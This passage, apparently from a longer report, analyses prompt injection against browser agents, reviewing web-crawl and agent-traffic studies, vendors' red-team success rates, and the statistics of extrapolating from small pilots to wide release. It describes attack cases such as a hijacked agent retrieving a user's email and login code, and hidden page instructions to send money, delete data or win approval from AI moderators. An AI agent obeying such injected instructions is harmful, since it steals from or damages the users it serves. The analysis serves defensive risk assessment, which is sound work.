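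Browser agents weaken this argument, because a hijacked agent can do the per-victim work that made the dog's-name attack too expensive. In Brave's attack on Comet, for example, the agent found the user's email address and login code by itself. A criminal could also have an AI model search stolen mail for a few cents per inbox, which would make the dog's-name attack profitable again.

Attackers still have some work to do, such as moving stolen money without getting caught and finding a new injection each time the company blocks the old one. This work may make most injections unprofitable. But Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on the cost per victim, which AI is likely to lower.

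### Injections on the public web

Three studies published in March and April 2026 looked for injections on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of a large web crawl from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches, partly in groups, and confirmed 15,387 as injections.

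| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing information | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several purposes. Most of the large first category consists of demands for random numbers or other nonsense, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine were for the AI system's own instructions and only four were for other secrets.

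Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the crawl. Comments and other posts by visitors, the route Brave used against Comet, accounted for 1.8%. The most popular sites had lower rates of injection, so agents probably encounter fewer injections than the page counts suggest.

The injections rarely worked. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of 100 injections, and the commercial closed models followed them in five of 800 runs. The models couldn't take actions, so this doesn't show how often an agent would have acted on the injections.

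The researchers also checked archived copies of the pages. Of the copies available from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This doesn't measure growth, because the researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and couldn't count older injections that had since disappeared. By January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in the body of a page had been removed or were no longer visible to the researchers' browser.

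The search missed injections that were behind a login, in images, in unfamiliar wording, in most other languages, or on sites that show them only to AI agents. A competent thief would use several of these methods, so the 13 attempts at theft it found are a minimum.

Google used a similar method, but had its Gemini model classify the matches before people reviewed them. It also found only a few attempts at data theft, most of them crude. Hardly anyone used the more advanced attacks researchers published in 2025, even though copying them would have taken almost no effort. Perhaps criminals didn't expect those attacks to pay, or companies had already blocked them.

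Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months, which would triple the number every year if it continued. But Google published no counts, and the rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 to 33 rather than from 2,500 to 3,300. The monthly crawls also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

Unit 42 used telemetry, the data that Palo Alto Networks collects while monitoring for threats. Some of its examples look more like crime, including hidden instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or buy a paid subscription. Of the injections, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get approval from an AI moderator.

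Unit 42 concludes that attackers have "actively weaponized" prompt injection, which seems too strong. It knew of no confirmed case in which an injection had fooled a working ad reviewer. It rated severity by what the injection asked for, so a single hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical, though Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it examined or how many injections it found, so its percentages can't show how common attacks are. Its parent company also sells protection against these attacks.

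### Injections that an agent met

*BrowseSafe++* started from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had opened between September 2025 and September 2026, rather than searching the public web. It narrowed these to about 1.1 million suspicious pages and had three AI models vote on each. The models found injections on 58,036 pages, or about 150 a day.

This is the closest thing to a public measurement of exposure, but the researchers don't report how many pages the agent opened in total. If it opened ten million a day, about one in 67,000 carried an injection that the researchers found, compared with one in 6,700 if it opened one million a day.

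Data theft was much more common on these pages than in the crawl. The finished collection has 38,675 pages, and 6,887 of them are labeled as having theft as the goal. However, 6,488 of the 38,675 came from an earlier benchmark, not from the agent's traffic. Even if all of those involved theft, so would 399 of the other 32,187, or 1.2%. That is about 15 times the share that Khodayari and colleagues found.

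The agent can access email and shared documents, which crawlers mostly can't reach, and this may explain part of the difference. Researchers or curious users testing the agent probably wrote some of the injections, and the study doesn't separate these from injections written by criminals.

The researchers also counted the distinct injections from the agent's traffic by the date on which each first appeared.

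| Period | New injections | Approximate number per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 1,600 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 4,500 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 1,400 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 2,500 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 1,400 |

The quarterly figures do not rise steadily. They peaked in the quarter when Perplexity made Comet free to everyone, which may simply be because the agent opened many more pages. The early figures could also include old injections, since one that had been on the web for years would count as new when the agent first encountered it. The researchers sampled some of the suspicious pages, so the totals partly reflect how the data was collected.

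None of these four studies documents a browser-agent user losing money or data to an injection. That is weak evidence that no user has, because the studies looked for injections rather than victims. A bank or the agent's developer would be more likely to have records of a loss.

### Two explanations for a quiet pilot

If a pilot ends without a known hijacking, the defences may have worked, or attackers may not have thought the users worth the effort. Suppose that 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day for 90 days, and that one task in 100,000 meets an injection. The agents would meet about nine injections. If 11.2% of injections succeed, the chance that all nine fail is 34%. If 1% succeed, it is 91%. A pilot with no hijackings is therefore less than three times as likely with the much better defences, even if the company notices every hijacking.

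Evidence from *BrowseSafe++* favours the second explanation. The injections the agent had encountered worked on at most 4% of tasks until an automated attacker revised them, so most of the originals were evidently too weak to test a good defence. This may not hold for email, which made up only 2% of the pages from the agent's traffic.

Companies could run the same test on their own products by collecting injections from real use, including some from a random sample of tasks that their monitors hadn't flagged, and replaying them in a closed test environment with the safeguards off. If many of the attacks worked, the safeguards would be a large part of why the pilot had few incidents. If few worked, the pilot would be weak evidence of how the agent would cope with a serious attacker.

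The sale of ready-made injection kits would be another warning sign. According to Computerwoche, similar kits let criminals scale up attacks quickly in the past, and the lack of them may have helped protect the Mac.

The most direct evidence would be the number of injections agents encounter per million tasks at each stage of a release, counted with the same detector. If exposure per task grows in proportion to Nᵃ, where N is the number of users, and the share of injections that succeed and the number of tasks per user stay the same, total hijackings grow in proportion to N¹⁺ᵃ. Ten times as many users would then lead to ten times as many hijackings if attackers ignored the agent's popularity (a = 0), about 32 times as many if a were 0.5, and 100 times as many if a were 1. Anthropic expanded Claude for Chrome from 1,000 users to every paid plan in less than four months, so it may already have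 enough data for a first estimate of a.

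## What a small pilot's rate can and cannot show about wide use

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many injections its users' agents encounter. Outsiders judging a wide release have to start from the results of test attacks, which measured different things at each stage.

| Release | Users with access | Source of the attacks | Attempts allowed | What the rate counts | Safeguards in the test | Field data published |
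|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | US Pro subscribers, number unknown | Attacks that had worked on older versions | Not stated | Share of 31 scenarios | Training and prompt, no monitor | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Synthetic examples and red-teamers' scenarios | Not stated | Share of cases | Model only | No |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 | Anthropic's testers | Not stated | Share of 123 cases | Off and on, no user approval | No |
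| Claude for Chrome, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | Share of attempts in which the agent saw the attack | Off and on | No |
| Atlas update, December 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | AI attacker trained by OpenAI | Not stated | No rate published | Not stated | No |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | All paid plans | Professional red-teamers | Probably 10 per environment | Share of attempts in which the agent saw the attack | Off and on | No |

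OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some field data, because both monitor real use. Other developers have disclosed even less. VentureBeat noted in a February 2026 comparison that Google had published only relative improvements for its Gemini 3 model, without absolute success rates for different kinds of agent.

The test also changed almost every time access widened, so the difference between two rows reflects new attacks as well as a new agent.

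### The case that a pilot rate is too low

The argument that a pilot rate understates the risk of wide use has four premises:

1. The test uses attacks that the company already knows about.
2. Attackers make more effort as more people use the agent.
3. The attack surface grows as the company adds functions.
4. Safeguards don't improve fast enough to make up for all this.

There is good evidence that tests rely on known attacks, as the table shows for Operator and for Claude in November 2025. Newer attacks succeeded much more often. Safeguards that held the attack success rate to 1.4% in November 2025 let through 16.7% of the red-teamers' attacks in the next test, though Anthropic had also changed other conditions. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

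Attackers may try harder as an agent gains users, but nobody has measured this. The number of new injections that Perplexity's agent encountered didn't rise steadily as its browser spread. Google suggests that attackers have shown limited interest so far partly because hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. If so, attackers may respond to an agent's capabilities as much as to its number of users, and their effort could jump even if the number of users stayed the same.

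The attack surface grew as companies widened access, for example when OpenAI let developers connect Operator's model to whole desktops. This growth comes from new functions rather than new users. A company could give an unchanged agent to ten times as many people without enlarging the attack surface. It could also remove a risky function as it expanded access, as Anthropic reportedly plans to do with Dispatch.

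The premise about safeguards is the most doubtful. For a user who gives the agent the same number of tasks, and for the same average harm per success, the risk changes by a simple product:

change in risk per user = change in exposure × change in success rate

Anthropic measured a 16.7% success rate for the red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025, and at most 0.3% on its newest models with those of August 2026. Exposure per user would have had to grow 56-fold in those nine months to cancel the improvement. Google measured a 32% rise on public web pages over three months, which would come to a factor of only 2.3 over nine months if it continued. Exposure through email may have grown faster, but 56-fold growth would be surprising.

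The 0.3% rate is probably too low, because Anthropic's safeguards have twice done much worse on the next set of attacks. If the rate again rose twelvefold, as it did from 1.4% to 16.7%, it would be 3.6%. Each user's risk would still have fallen unless exposure had more than quadrupled.

A pilot rate probably understates how often a skilled attacker with new methods would succeed against the same version of the agent, because the pilot relied on known attacks. The total number of hijackings very likely rises as access widens, since going from a thousand users to ten million multiplies the opportunities by 10,000 and no published result establishes an improvement large enough to offset that. Nobody has shown that each user's risk also rises.

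### Reasons the rate may be too high

Three testing choices tend to raise the rate above what an ordinary attack on an attentive user would achieve. OpenAI chose hard scenarios for Operator, Anthropic ran tests without a user to refuse actions, and some of Anthropic's later tests let attackers practise on the test scenarios.

Injections on real web pages are mostly much weaker than the ones in these tests. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages containing real injections, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved more of the page's structure. These rates measure compliance during summarisation rather than hijacking, but they suggest that 11.2% is too high for the average injection on the public web.

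A pilot's success rate can overstate how often the average injection works and still understate how often the dangerous ones do. Suppose 99% of the injections agents encounter are crude and work 0.1% of the time, while the other 1% come from skilled attackers and work 30% of the time. The overall success rate would be about 0.4%, far below the pilot's 11.2%, but skilled attackers would account for three-quarters of the successes and probably even more of the harm.

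### A quiet month with a thousand users

The example below illustrates the effect of scale. It assumes that each user gives the agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, with ten pages per task. The pilot uses Anthropic's 11.2% rate from August 2025, and the wide release uses Anthropic's 1.4% rate from November 2025. The injection densities are also assumptions.

| | Pilot | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 10 million |
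| Pages opened | 6 million | 60 billion |
| Injections per million pages | 1 | 10 |
| Injections encountered | 6 | 600,000 |
| Success rate | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Expected hijackings | 0.67 | 8,400 |
| Expected hijackings per 1,000 users | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Even though one attack in nine works, the company has about a 49% chance (0.888⁶) of finishing the pilot month without a hijacking, because the pilot meets only six injections. In the wide release, it should expect 280 hijackings a day. Each user's risk is only a quarter higher than in the pilot, because the eightfold drop in the success rate nearly offsets the tenfold rise in exposure. Almost all of the increase in total hijackings comes from the larger number of users.

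The result depends heavily on the assumed values. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million, which is close to the density assumed for the wide release, but most of those weren't meant to harm a user. They found attempts to steal information on only ten pages in their whole collection, or at most one page in 120 million. If we count only theft and assume the pilot starts from that density, the wide release would see about 70 thefts a month, even with the tenfold rise. But if attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, as the red-teamers' did against the November safeguards, the original 8,400 hijackings would become about 100,000.

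A pilot would have to be larger to be informative. At this pilot's density and success rate, it would take about 4,500 users for a month to have a 95% chance of at least one hijacking, because the expected number has to be about three. At a success rate of 1.4%, it would take about 36,000 users for a month. If the company notices only one hijacking in ten, it would need ten times as many users to have the same chance of noticing one.

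These figures assume that injections arrive separately, but an attacker can send many at once by mailing a whole customer list. Suppose the pilot's only exposure is a 1% chance that a mass mailing reaches 600 of its users. The expected number of injections is still six, but the pilot now has a 99% chance of receiving none and a 1% chance of about 67 hijackings. A month without incidents would therefore be almost no evidence of how well the agent resists attack.

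### What a perfect score rules out

A company can stage many more attacks than a small pilot would encounter. In July 2026 Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such results, the rule of three. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. It follows from the equation behind the limits for the pilot's browser-specific attacks:

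(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If only the 129 scenarios count as independent, the limit is 2.3%.

The truth is probably in between, and the results without safeguards give a rough idea of where. About 48 attempts succeeded against the unprotected Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios. Even if the successes were spread evenly across those scenarios, the correlation between attempts in the same scenario would be about 0.35. The effective-sample formula would then count the 1,290 attempts as about 310 independent ones, which would put the limit at about 1%. The correlation may be different with auto mode on, but it can't be estimated there because no attack succeeded.

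| Independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Hijackings per 600,000 injections at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,290 | 0.23% | 1,400 |
| 310 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 129 | 2.3% | 14,000 |

The last column uses the wide release from the example. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But on the most cautious count, a perfect score can't rule out the 1.4% success rate that led to 8,400 hijackings. Anthropic would need about 1.8 million independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of hijackings in a month with 600,000 injections is below one.

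Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Results for one model can differ widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, which by the rule of three would put the rate there below 1.5%. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat a test with no successful attacks as proof of safety, since it still warns users that Claude in Chrome "carries inherent risks".

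### Why a good record counts for less against an attacker

Safety engineers also have to decide how far to rely on a clean record. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, a manufacturer can sometimes make a "proven in use" argument for an existing component. This argument rests partly on the component's record in operation and doesn't require showing that the component's designers followed the standard's methods.

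Guidance on the standard, which the automation company Omron reproduces in its online knowledge base, requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ at all, the applicant must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds practical requirements, including recorded hours of use, a log of firmware revisions and a formal system for telling dangerous failures from safe ones.

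A company with a browser agent could meet some of these requirements. It can easily log hours and versions, but it can't count dangerous failures it doesn't notice. Frequent updates are a bigger problem. OpenAI replaced the model in Operator after four months, and the old model's record doesn't automatically carry over to the new one.

The requirement for similar conditions is the hardest to meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a test can predict a program's reliability only if its inputs are statistically representative of real use. Even without an attacker, the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another. Attackers also change the inputs in response to the program. A safeguard that blocks one kind of injection gives them a reason to send another, so the agent's success changes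 the conditions it later faces.

An attacker can also make a rare fault cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. It would be reasonable to leave such a fault alone in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers a weakness in a browser agent that innocent pages would trigger just as rarely can email the trigger to every user the same day.

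Even under stable conditions, a clean record supports only modest claims. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability, Littlewood and Strigini derive the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failure:

chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any run without a hijacking, such an observer should see a 50% chance that another run of the same length will also have none. In the example, a pilot without a hijacking covers 6 million pages, which ten million users would open in just over four minutes. The observer would put the chance of no hijackings on the first day of wide use at 0.3%, even if attackers made no extra effort.

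A company also has test results from staged attacks, so it shouldn't start from complete ignorance. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a short trial then adds little to what the engineers already believed. Someone who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before the test. Most of the confidence in a wide release of a browser agent would similarly have to come from the staged attacks, so it would depend on how well those attacks represent future ones.

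Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their earlier argument was basically valid. They rejected some readers' assumption that it set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They also noted that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test equipment could be trusted. Similarly, Anthropic might be able to run 1.8 million staged attacks on a browser agent, but it would still have to show that they resembled next year's attacks.

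They also suggested that a system might first be put into use with less demanding requirements, as an open decision about acceptable risk. That is a good justification for a pilot, because a company can accept an 11.2% attack success rate for 1,000 users without claiming that the rate would be acceptable for ten million.

A pilot's record is much more useful for mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes, five of them potentially serious or hard to reverse, such as a medication reminder with the wrong date. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 8% to 21%. The pilot in the example includes 600,000 tasks, so carefully checking even a small fraction of them, chosen at random, would measure its mistake rate much more precisely. The result should carry over to a wide release if the new users ask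 for similar things, because these mistakes don't depend on someone looking for ways to confuse the agent.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that a small test or beta release would miss. The paper mainly covers requests that might get a chatbot to reveal dangerous information, but a small agent pilot poses a similar statistical problem.

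An ordinary test records whether each query produced the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that it would, for example by running the same query many times. A query that works 1% of the time looks harmless if a tester tries it once. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. To do this, they convert each probability p into a score:

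s = −ln(−ln p)

Among the most dangerous queries, the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the others.

| Number of queries | Success probability of the most dangerous query | Source |
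|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The most dangerous query in the test works only one time in a hundred, but a release with 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that works about one time in eight.

The researchers checked their forecasts against much larger sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this fell to 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. That is impressive for predicting events that never occurred in the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release. With that margin, a forecast of 8,400 hijackings could mean anywhere from 840 to 84,000.

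The method assumes that the queries after release come from the same source as those in the test. The adversaries in the misuse experiments didn't adapt, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones might. They also didn't test forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many queries, whereas in the example the number of injections grows 100,000-fold between the pilot and the wide release. The pilot also has only six injections, and the method needs ten scores to fit its line.

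A company could instead apply the method to staged attacks, to get more information out of a test in which no attack succeeds. An injection that works 3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test like Anthropic's, so it would usually look no more dangerous than one that never works. Hundreds of attempts would reveal the difference, but they would be expensive because each requires the agent to carry out a whole task. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

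The forecast would still cover only attacks like the staged ones. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, because those attacks already exist, but a low one is a much weaker reason to go ahead, since attackers can write new kinds of attack.

The method is more promising for guiding gradual expansion. Jones and colleagues propose refitting the forecast during deployment, which makes it less sensitive to changes in the queries. A company could replay the injections from one stage in a closed environment, forecast the next stage, and then check the forecast before expanding again. At one injection per million pages, 10,000 users would encounter about 60 a month, enough to fit the line if the company finds most of them. If it expanded tenfold at a time, it could check its forecasts three times between 10,000 and ten million users. A forecast that was far too low would be a warning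 that attackers had changed their methods.
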